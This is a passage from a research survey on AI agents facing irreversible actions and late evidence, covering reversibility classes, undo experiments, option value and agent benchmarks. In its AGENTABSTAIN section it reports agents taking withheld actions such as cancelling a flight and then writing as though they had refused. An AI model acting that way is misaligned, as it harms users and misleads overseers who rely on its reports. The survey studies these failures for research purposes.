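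The closest human comparison is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), in which experts were given pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which idea in each pair had performed better. On 45 pairs, the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, averaged 60%.

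The results seem to have been partly predictable, even though the experts failed to predict them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same questions right. That is only 29 correct answers against the experts' 22, so the comparison is rough. The full test of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on it from about 52% to 77%, and the model couldn't have memorised the results because the ideas came from after its training data ended. On a small set of unpublished projects, the trained model was right 63.6% of the time.

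*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%. The starting figure is far below the 50% expected from a single guess, so the increase probably overstates how much the model learned about research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate project despite its name, had AI safety researchers choose between research proposals. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there were no outcomes to show whether the models were wrong when they disagreed with the researchers.

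The Freeciv judge is better evidence that models can improve at choices with late consequences, because its labels came from repeated outcomes. Its accuracy on traps rose from 26%, the same as the weakest frontier models, to 77.5%, so at least half of the trap pairs were predictable from information that the untrained model had misread. But it did poorly when the delay was longest. Between turns 10 and 29 of a 120-turn game, its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.1 with the final score, compared with about 0.35 for the scoreboard.

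## Irreversible actions and dead ends

Late evidence is still useful if the agent can go back and choose again. An engineer who learns after 30 hours that a table layout is too slow can return to the old database and try another layout. But a supplier that realises in round six that its opening price was too low can't withdraw the offer.

### Reversibility in planning theory

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi is reversible because the player can move the disk back. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, pushing a box into a corner is irreversible.

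The definition sets no limit on what the restoring sequence may cost, so it counts even the grower's sowing as reversible.

An irreversible action does harm only if it closes off the goal. In 2005 the computer scientist Jörg Hoffmann sorted planning domains, which are families of similar problems, into four classes by their dead ends:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Every action has an inverse, so there are no dead ends | Tower of Hanoi |
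| Harmless | Some actions have no inverse, but the goal always stays within reach | Painting a fence that has to end up painted |
| Recognised | Dead ends exist, and the planner detects all of them | Sokoban with a single box, stuck in a corner |
| Unrecognised | The planner mistakes at least one dead end for an ordinary state | A supplier that has spent too much to win |

Whether a planner recognises a dead end depends on how it estimates the distance to the goal. Hoffmann studied planners that solve an easier version of the problem, in which anything that becomes true stays true. If the easier version has no solution, the state must be a dead end. These planners can detect the dead end with the single Sokoban box because no action can move the box, even in the easier version.

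The overspent supplier passes the test even though it has already lost. Suppose its early offers have left it with $20,000, and winning requires $15,000 for faster delivery and another $15,000 for a longer warranty. In the easier version, paying for delivery doesn't use up any money, so the supplier can pay for both, and the planner calculates that the goal is two steps away.

Dead ends are hardest to handle when the planner doesn't recognise them, because it has no signal to turn back. If six rounds of a negotiation remain with three options in each, the planner may try all 729 ways of finishing before it considers a different opening price. An agent in a live negotiation will keep making offers that can't benefit it.

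### Degrees of reversibility

Reinforcement learning researchers have measured reversibility by degree. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite one such measure, relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed to discourage AI systems from causing side effects. It compares the states an agent can reach now with those it could have reached by doing nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(W(s) − N(s), 0)

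Here W(s) is how easily the agent could reach state s if it had waited, and N(s) is how easily it can reach s now. Both run from 0 to 1.

The grower's seed can be in one of three states: in the bag, in the north field or in the south field. Before sowing, the grower can reach all three. Sowing either field leaves only one reachable, so if reachable states count as 1 and unreachable ones as 0, the relative reachability penalty is 2/3 for both fields. The penalty measures lost options in general and doesn't distinguish the field that produces a crop from the field that floods.

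Other methods learn reversibility from experience. One trains a second policy to return to the starting state and measures reversibility by that policy's expected success. Another trains a model to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably hard to reverse. This inference can be wrong, because a daily routine also has a predictable order even when every step is easy to undo.

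### Classes for AI agents' actions

In 2026, several groups classified the tools that AI agents use, such as commands to edit a file, book a flight or send a payment. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes. The other two schemes have five each, but they divide actions differently:

| After the action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
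| Nothing has changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Not scored |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable | T1, or T2 if a condition must hold |
| The agent can reach an acceptable substitute at a cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | T3 |
| Recovery takes another person or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | No separate class |
| The effect is permanent | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | T4 for using something up, T5 for outside effects |

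Actions differ in how fully they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, and deleting a newly created file restores the earlier state. Cancelling a flight for a fee only compensates for the booking, because the fee is lost, and a settled payment is permanent.

The schemes classify email differently depending on whether they count other people's knowledge as part of the state. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as permanent because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

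People can also disagree when they use the same scheme. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with AI help, and one of them then reviewed a sample, again with AI help. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Kang and colleagues turn their tiers into a score from 0 to 1 and score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. Ten steps that score 0.9 each therefore score 0.9 together. If 0.9 were each step's independent chance of being reversible, the agent could undo all ten only 35% of the time.

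They then blocked every action that scored below 0.8 in simulated customer service. Average reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. On airline tasks, the four weakest models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score of the strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Its score on retail tasks also fell, from 0.38 to 0.17. This is probably because some requests require an irreversible action, so an agent that never takes one can't complete them.

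### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have effects the agent can undo exactly. The ratio is easy to calculate before work starts, but it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool.

Suppose the supplier has four tools, for reading the terms, looking up costs, drafting an offer and submitting it. The engineer also has four, for reading old records, writing to the new database, comparing the two, and signing off so that the company deletes the old database. Only submitting and signing off are permanent, so three of the four tools in each task are reversible. Both tasks therefore have a ratio of 0.75, even though the supplier submits twelve offers and the engineer signs off once.

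Zhai and colleagues also infer that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. In the invented examples above, the formula gives at least 150 such actions for the 600-action migration and at least 15 for the 60-action negotiation, but the actual numbers are 1 and 12.

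### Can better planning lower the cost of a permanent action?

The ratio is part of a theory about users who change their minds while an agent is working. Zhai and colleagues' main proposition covers any action the agent has already taken that conflicts with the new request. If the action changed nothing, the agent has nothing to repair, and if the agent can undo the action exactly, it only has to do that. If the agent can only compensate for the action, it can't avoid having to do so. If the action is permanent, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. Zhai and colleagues conclude that no improvement in the planner, the prompt or the model can reduce the compensation needed in the third case or the shortfall in the fourth.

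The proposition follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it is hard to dispute once the agent has acted. But it doesn't show that the agent had to act when it did. A better planner might have left the payment until last or asked the user to confirm the date first. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps, which is a planning decision.

Even after an action is taken, how hard it is to remedy may depend on the agent. The proposition treats each action's class and remedy as fixed, but a more capable agent may find an easier remedy, or recover a deleted file that a weaker agent would give up on.

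Zhai and colleagues tested the theory on simulated jobs such as planning an event or a trip, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. They varied the reversibility ratio by switching tools on and off, and a separate AI judge scored each result from 1 to 5:

| Reversibility ratio | Knew the final request from the start | Learned of the change midway and undid the conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
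| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

Scores fell even for the agent that knew the final request from the start and had nothing to undo, so switching tools on must have made the jobs harder in some other way too. The gap between the two agents is a better measure of how much undoing work lowered scores. It was largest at a ratio of 0.75 rather than at the lowest ratio. At 0.25, an agent that carried on under the new request without undoing anything also scored 2.92.

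The experiment more strongly supports undoing selectively. Across all ratios, an agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting action discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, while one that started over discarded 11.4. Their quality scores were similar, at 3.07 and 3.17.

### ScienceWorld and mistakes that end the task

*ScienceWorld* (2022) introduced a text simulator in which agents type commands to carry out school science tasks, such as finding a living thing or measuring a melting point. In many tasks, the agent must use the command "focus" to indicate the object it has chosen, and focusing on the wrong object ends the attempt as a failure.

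How much such a mistake lowers an agent's average score depends on how failures are scored. The simulator gives a failed attempt −100 points, while *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) counts it as 0. An agent that fails this way in 30% of its runs and averages 80 points in the others would average 26 under the simulator's rule and 56 under the paper's.

Results on ScienceWorld provide evidence that foresight prevents mistakes. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to monitor Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each action, the smaller model either warned of a coming failure or gave no advice, and Claude could then choose a different action. Claude's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9%. In an earlier version that gave advice at every step, predicting only the next observation raised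 success to 58.5%, while predicting events up to the next subgoal raised it to 66.7%.

The smaller model had learned from runs in the same simulator, so part of the gain comes from knowledge specific to it. The warnings also covered actions that would only waste time. But the result shows the limits of Zhai and colleagues' proposition, because an adviser that can't reverse a wrong focus can still prevent it.

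### How much a second chance is worth

A small extension of the formula p^n shows what repair adds. Let p be the chance that the agent picks the right option, and r the chance that it notices and undoes a wrong one. The agent is right immediately with probability p. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and it then has a chance r of catching the error and a chance p of choosing correctly the second time. Each decision therefore succeeds with probability

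p + (1 − p) × r × p

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that comes to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The migration's three decisions then all succeed 96% of the time (0.988³), up from 86%. In the negotiation r is zero because every offer is binding, so the supplier's chance stays at 54%. If the supplier could withdraw its offers, its chance would rise to 87%. That gain is about three times the engineer's because the negotiation has more decisions to get wrong.

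The formula assumes that the agent never undoes a good choice. Suppose it does so with probability f and then chooses again. Undoing a good choice costs p × f × (1 − p) on average, and the net gain from repair becomes

p × (1 − p) × (r − f)

An agent gains nothing from undoing choices if it is as likely to undo a good choice as a bad one. The gain is largest when the agent chooses correctly half the time (p = 0.5) and small when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

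An r of 0.8 may be too high. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, agents acted on contrary evidence in only 7 of the 68 cases where it appeared. If r were 0.1, repair would raise the migration's chance of success only from 86% to 87%. The true r is probably higher than 0.1, since the sample left out successful runs.

An agent's second choice may not have the same chance of being right as its first. It may do better after ruling out one option, but if it misunderstood the task, it may repeat its error.

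### Experiments with an undo command

Comparing a reversible task with an irreversible one rarely isolates the effect of irreversibility. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Sokoban, where some moves cannot be undone, and on a sliding puzzle in which the player can take back any move. Success rates were 35.9% on Sokoban and 60.9% on the sliding puzzle. But the models could stop to look and plan only 6 times in Sokoban, compared with 15 in the sliding puzzle, and the puzzles differ in many other ways.

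A better test gives the same agent the same tasks with and without an undo command. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back To Move Forward*, did this in four simulated environments, including MineSweeper and ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. Their command returned the environment to an earlier state. One agent had ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other had also practised rewinding:

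| Environment | Ordinary training, no rewind | Ordinary training, rewind | Rewind training, no rewind | Rewind training, rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 54.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 63.5% |
| Sokoban | 70.3% | 68.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| ALFWorld | 91.3% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

The agent with ordinary training did slightly worse with the rewind command in every environment. This fits the formula if the agent was no more likely to undo a bad choice than a good one. Rewinding also used some of the 60 model calls each agent had per task.

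For the agent that had practised, rewinding removed about 47% of the failures in Sokoban and 11 to 18% elsewhere. We should expect the largest benefit in Sokoban, because a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable without ending the attempt. In MineSweeper, hitting a mine ended the attempt, so the agent couldn't rewind its most serious mistakes.

When Ye and colleagues let the agent return after hitting a mine, for up to three attempts, its MineSweeper success rate reached 95.3% within the same limit of 60 calls. The agent could avoid mines it had already hit, and before returning it wrote a summary of what had gone wrong. When it kept only the raw record of the failed moves, its success rate was 69.7%, so most of the benefit depended on what it learned from the failure.

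In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested undo and written lessons in ScienceWorld, both separately and together. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with neither, 69.4% with undo alone, 70.5% with written lessons alone, and 76.8% with both. Undo therefore added 6.3 points when the agent also kept its lessons. The percentages correspond to a test of 271 tasks, so the difference is 17 tasks, and some of it could be chance.

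Undoing work frequently can lower a model's success rate. Yu and colleagues tested an older method that undid work about three times per task, compared with about once for theirs. The older method reduced DeepSeek-V3's success rate to 53.5%, but slightly raised that of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 70.1% to 72.3%.

### Why reversibility is hard to measure

All these experiments used simulators that can restore an earlier state perfectly. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration outside a simulator. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

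Their tests show how easily an apparent undo can fail. They had an agent edit a file, had a second person change another paragraph, and then restored the agent's backup. This returned the file to its original state but erased the second person's work. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file alone, so the agent's edit wasn't undone. In another test, closing a browser tab destroyed an unsaved draft in Safari, while Chromium and Firefox recovered the same text, so an action's name alone can't determine its class.

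Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on the time and money available. An engineer who discovers the bad layout at hour 30 can still redo the work if the deadline is hour 80, but not if it is hour 40. A cancellation fee that a large company could easily pay could ruin a small supplier. A yes-or-no label, such as METR's for irreversible mistakes, can't record these differences.

Making someone forget information is harder than restoring a file. Even if a buyer let a supplier withdraw its opening price, the buyer would still know how low the supplier had been willing to go.

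An agent can also make a task more reversible, for example by backing up a file before editing it or by running a risky script on a copy of the database. But backups cover only some actions. Waghmare and Sufi looked at 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, and only 15 met their conditions for a private backup. In a simulation, all 15 files could be restored exactly.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent in ALFWorld proposed four actions at each step, tried each one in a copy of the environment, and carried out the one whose result looked most promising. It succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% when it chose by majority vote among its proposals. It did nearly as well, at 66.4%, when it used a trained model to predict the results instead of the copy.

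The predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Rehearsal is similarly less reliable for a supplier that has to guess its rivals' costs when testing an opening price than for an engineer who can test a migration on a nearly perfect copy.

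## When to commit and when to wait

An agent that can't rehearse an irreversible action may still be able to postpone it. Postponing helps only if the agent will learn something in the meantime that could change its choice. Sowing is permanent, but the grower gains nothing by delaying it if he already knows which field floods, or if nobody will ever find out. But if the town hall will publish its flood map next week, a grower who sows today can't use it to choose a field. The OECD lists the same three conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

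### Option value

Economists call what the hasty grower gives up option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. An owner can develop a piece of land this year or leave it alone, and development is permanent. Next year the owner will learn how much the land is worth developed (D) and preserved (P). An owner who has left the land alone can then choose whichever is worth more. An owner who had to settle next year's use in advance could only choose the better average. The option value is the difference:

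E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Suppose D will be 10 or 0, with equal chances, and P is always 4. An owner who waits gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. An owner who decides in advance chooses development and gets 5 on average, so the option value is 2. Option value can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies. In *TIØ 1*, a lecture on energy finance, Siddiqui (2011) works through their example of a factory. The factory costs $1,600 to build, makes one widget a year forever, and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

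If the company builds now, it sells one widget for $200 immediately and then expects an average of $200 a year. At 10% interest, $200 a year forever is worth $2,000 today, so the project is worth

200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = $600

The usual rule is to invest whenever this figure is positive. But the company could also wait a year and build only if the price rises to $300. The factory would then be worth 300 + 3,000 = $3,300, for a profit of $1,700. Allowing for the one-in-two chance and a year's interest, the plan to wait is worth

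½ × 1,700 / 1.1 = $773

The option to wait therefore adds $173, which is a gain of $227 minus a cost of $55, after rounding. The gain comes from avoiding paying $1,600 for a factory that would be worth only $1,100 if the price falls. Waiting costs $55 because the company loses $200 in sales and saves only $145 by paying for the factory a year later.

Economists have used "option value" for both the $227 and the $173. Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's version was formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's version, the value of learning to someone who has already waited, from Dixit and Pindyck's, the net value of waiting.

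The size of a possible price rise has no effect on whether to wait. If the high price were $500 instead of $300, both plans would be worth $1,000 more, and waiting would still be ahead by $173. The company would own the factory under either plan if the price rose, so waiting helps only by protecting it from a fall in price.

If the company in this example could sell the factory back next year for the full $1,600, building now would be worth $827, and waiting would have no advantage. But if it would get back less than $1,480, a loss of more than 7.5%, waiting would be better. An agent may therefore do well to postpone even an action it can mostly undo.

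### When waiting loses

The general rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is to commit only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. For the factory, waiting costs $55 and the information is worth $227, so the company should wait.

The threat of a rival can make building now better than waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a competitor that might soon enter a market with room for only one firm. If the company would get nothing once the rival had entered, a 23% chance of that happening during the year would be enough to justify building now.

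The company should also build now if holding the site for a year costs more than $173, or if its right to build is about to expire. Siddiqui calculates that it should do the same if the factory costs less than about $1,283. A cheap factory loses little when the price falls, so avoiding that loss isn't worth giving up a year's sales.

Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. Suppose the company can't observe next year's price unless it sells widgets itself. If it does nothing for a year, it learns nothing, and the project is worth only $545. But if a $100 trial batch would reveal the price, starting with the batch would be worth $673, more than building immediately. Siddiqui makes a similar point about uncertain construction costs, which a company may discover only by building the first phase.

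### A measure of what waiting is worth

Option-value theory suggests a way to measure this property of a task:

commit-or-wait value = value of the best policy that may wait or probe − value of the best policy that must commit at once

A probe is an action taken to learn something, such as the trial batch. Fisher describes the option value of an investment as a difference of this kind, but no AI benchmark appears to have used it as a score.

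The measure works for chances of success as well as for money. If the grower has no idea which field floods, sowing today succeeds at most half the time. Waiting a week for the map raises that to 100%, so the commit-or-wait value is 50 percentage points. The value would fall to 40 points if the delay carried a 10% chance of losing the crop to frost, and to zero if the town hall had no map.

The commit-or-wait value can differ sharply from the number of irreversible actions. In the 90-minute negotiation, a supplier makes twelve binding offers but learns nothing useful by holding one back until the end of the round, so the value is close to zero. It would be positive if the supplier could get a firm quote from a delivery company before making its offer. The 40-hour migration has only one irreversible action, signing off, but an engineer who had to sign off on the first day couldn't test anything,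 so its commit-or-wait value could be large.

A large value means that haste would make the outcome much worse, but the task may still be easy. Replacing a database can have a large value, even though any competent engineer knows to test the new database before deleting the old one. Researchers can currently calculate the measure only for small artificial tasks, because it requires the best possible policy and the probabilities of everything the agent might learn.

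### Agents that act too soon

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should hold back. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one task where the agent has everything it needs and should act, and a version with a single change that makes acting wrong, where the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the changed version of the task, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

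Each pair has one task that calls for action and one that calls for restraint, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Models handled 80.6% of the action tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the restraint tasks. A model that completed the action task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back in the other. All 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier.

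The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something. About half the pairs asked for a change, such as deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. When the agents should have held back, they did so 58.5% of the time on tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% on tasks that asked only for information. This is only indirect evidence about irreversibility, because Liu and colleagues counted both saving a draft and making a payment as changes.

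In 115 of the runs that called for restraint (2.6%), an agent took an action it should have withheld and then wrote as though it had refused. This happened in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved a change. Liu and colleagues call it false assurance, but in some cases the agent seems instead to have noticed the problem only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a user's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the instructions first would have taken almost no effort and kept the ticket.

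On tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of agents' failures to hold back came after a tool had already returned evidence of it.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the way developers train and score agents encourages them to act when they should wait. Many benchmarks give credit only for finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail will sometimes score, while one that stops to ask may get nothing. Training on such scores gives an agent no incentive to wait, even when waiting would help the user. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a safeguard that blocks an action until the agent has the information, evidence or permission it needs. Across 144 scenarios, it stopped 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and kept 75 to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

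### When looking removes an option

Looking before acting can itself do harm. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and opening a message may send the sender a read receipt. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models notice when looking does harm, using 60 short stories small enough for a computer to solve exactly.

In each story, the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change what happened. Whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe needs its dragon head loaded onto a van and has to go to the right gate. There is a 70% chance the head was left behind, but the agent can go back and load it. A parade notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall.

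The best plan, which always succeeds, is to read the notice, ignore the photo, and load the head. An agent that looks at the photo first will see the head in the hall 70% of the time and then can't load it, so its chance of success falls to 30%. An agent that reads nothing has to guess the gate and succeeds half the time.

Zhang scores each step by its regret, which is how much the step lowers the best chance of success still available. Reading the photo has a regret of 70 points. Zhang's results can also be used to calculate the commit-or-wait value, which measures the task rather than the agent's mistakes. In the 30 stories with a trap record like the photo, the best policy succeeds 90% of the time on average, and a policy that commits at once without reading anything succeeds 66% of the time, so the commit-or-wait value is 24 points. A policy that reads everything succeeds only 40% of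 the time.

Five models played each of these 30 stories 12 times. The best policy would have succeeded in 91% of the same runs:

| Model | Read the trap record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects, so the stories themselves weren't too hard. They also seemed to understand the rule. After reading a trap record that ruled out the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried that change, and Sonnet usually predicted it would fail.

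They failed to apply the rule before reading. In a story about calligraphy scrolls, Haiku worked out that travelling back immediately would succeed 60% of the time and that the photo might rule out success altogether. It read the photo without comparing the two plans, which cut its chance of success to 30%.

Reminding these three models that reading a record can make some changes impossible reduced trap readings. A single sentence below the list of records removed between a third and a half of them, and attaching the same reminder to every record cut them to between 1 and 6%. Naming what each record would lock did no better, so the models could infer this once reminded. They still read the records they needed.

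The time-travel rule is artificial and makes the downside of looking much more explicit than it would be in real work. Claude Opus 5.5 both drafted and checked the stories, and Zhang is the only person who has validated them. The result is still a reason to be wary of agents that gather information by habit.

### When the agent can undo the action

Waiting is less valuable when an action can be reversed, so an agent should be more willing to act when it has an undo command. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as one to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations match that name. In the main version, the tool description lists cancellation as permanent.

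In one setting, the search displayed one reservation but reported that there were two, and the agent could open the other with one more search. Even then, 23 of 36 older models acted instead of waiting in more than half of their runs. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second record and never acted. gpt-oss-120b acted in 95% of runs at low reasoning effort but 3% at high effort. When the search gave no sign of a second reservation, however, the three newer models acted in 93 to 100% of runs.

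Zhao and colleagues then gave 13 of the older models a restore command and changed the tool's description to say that they could undo the action at any time. When the request began with an unambiguous cancellation and then named the ambiguous one, four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than when the action was permanent. When the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three models acted 29 to 38 points more often. In the second setting, nine of the 13 had already acted in at least 94% of runs when the action was permanent, so only four could increase much.

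This differs from Liu and colleagues' finding that agents were no more careful when a task involved a change. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues stated whether the action was permanent, while Liu and colleagues compared different kinds of task. Zhang's reminders also worked best when attached to the thing they described. However, Zhang cites another benchmark in which notes about a tool's effects made no measurable difference.

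Acting sooner is reasonable when an action is reversible, but an undo command protects users only if they know they may need it. Zhao and colleagues' standard allows an agent to act on an unsettled assumption if it tells the user while there is still time to reverse the action. The 13 older models rarely told the user. When the search had reported two matches, 12 of them acted at least some of the time, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the reversible version on the three newer models.

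## Which measure best predicts success in open-world strategy

A rewind command raised one agent's success at Sokoban by 11 percentage points. On TASTE-BENCH, models' accuracy fell by 41 points as the deciding evidence came later. These figures don't show whether reversibility or evidence delay matters more, because the first is the effect of a command on a puzzle and the second is a difference between groups of questions about software.

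### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to test how well each measure predicts the same outcome, such as winning, for the same agents on the same tasks. It also has to separate measures of the task from measures of the agent, because the outcome of a run can influence an agent measure taken from that run. For example, a losing supplier has good reason to drop its plan, so dropped plans would correlate with losing even if they never caused it.

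The comparison also has to use tasks that were not used to fit the model, because a model with enough measures can fit almost any set of past results.

Item response theory, a method for scoring exams such as the SAT, supplies a common scale. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

success = σ(ability − difficulty)

METR's formula has the same form and uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Another measure can improve on duration by estimating difficulty more accurately.

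In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of new tasks in four software benchmarks. AI models graded each task on 15 features, such as how easy it is to check the result and how much specialist knowledge it takes, and a linear formula turned the grades into a predicted difficulty. Ge and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure.

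On SWE-bench Verified, the graded features reached an AUC of 0.84. Predicting from each agent's average success rate, which ignores the task, gave 0.72. Using task difficulties fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted, gave 0.95. The features closed about 54% of the gap between these two baselines. On two benchmarks that supplied no training data, they closed only 37% and 39%.

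Krsteski and Meyer (2026) showed in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that a high AUC can be misleading. On 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. They therefore checked whether predictions ranked tasks correctly within each benchmark. Predictions from their best set of features had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured difficulty when similar tasks were available for training, and 0.23 on an unseen benchmark. None of the 17 benchmarks is a strategy game.

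*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that fixed properties of a task's code and prompt, which can be measured without an AI grader, predict success. Rated demands can therefore predict success in software, though less well on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Raters of strategy tasks would have less information than raters of coding tasks, because a negotiation or a war plan has no solution file to consult. In a separate test by Ge and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, grades based only on the instructions reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 when the graders also had the code, the tests and a correct solution.

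### Full games of Civilization

Civilization VI is a strategy game in which players found cities, research technologies and try to win by one of six routes, such as conquest or a space programme. A game can last more than 300 turns, and some choices, such as where to found a city, are permanent. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, September 2026) reported that AI agents won three of 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents.

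| Model | Games | Wins | Own commitments carried out within ten turns | Defeats with no check on rivals in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 48.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 65.8% | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 63.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | Not measured | 0 of 1 |

Neither wins nor final scores separated the models. Scores varied about as much between games by the same model as between models. Andrews and colleagues tried 13 measures, and the share of the map explored by turn 100 separated the models best (p = 0.0065). If the 13 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 8% of the time. Exploration distinguished models from each other rather than winners from losers.

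#### Two measures of behaviour

Andrews and colleagues therefore examined what the agents did during the games. A human player sees a map, a score and warnings on the screen without asking, but these agents saw only what they requested through one of 76 tools. The *proactive monitoring rate* is the share of an agent's tool calls that check the wider strategic situation, excluding calls that only run the game, such as ending a turn.

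The rate was between 1% and 2.1% for every model. The agents' instructions advised them to check all players' progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent didn't check at all in the last 20 turns.

The other measure, RAG@10, is the share of an agent's stated commitments that it carries out within ten turns, with half credit for partial completion. RAG stands for "reflection–action gap", though a higher score means a smaller gap. The agents recorded their commitments in a diary, with entries such as "found second city". An agent that wrote down ten commitments, completed five and partly completed two would score 60%.

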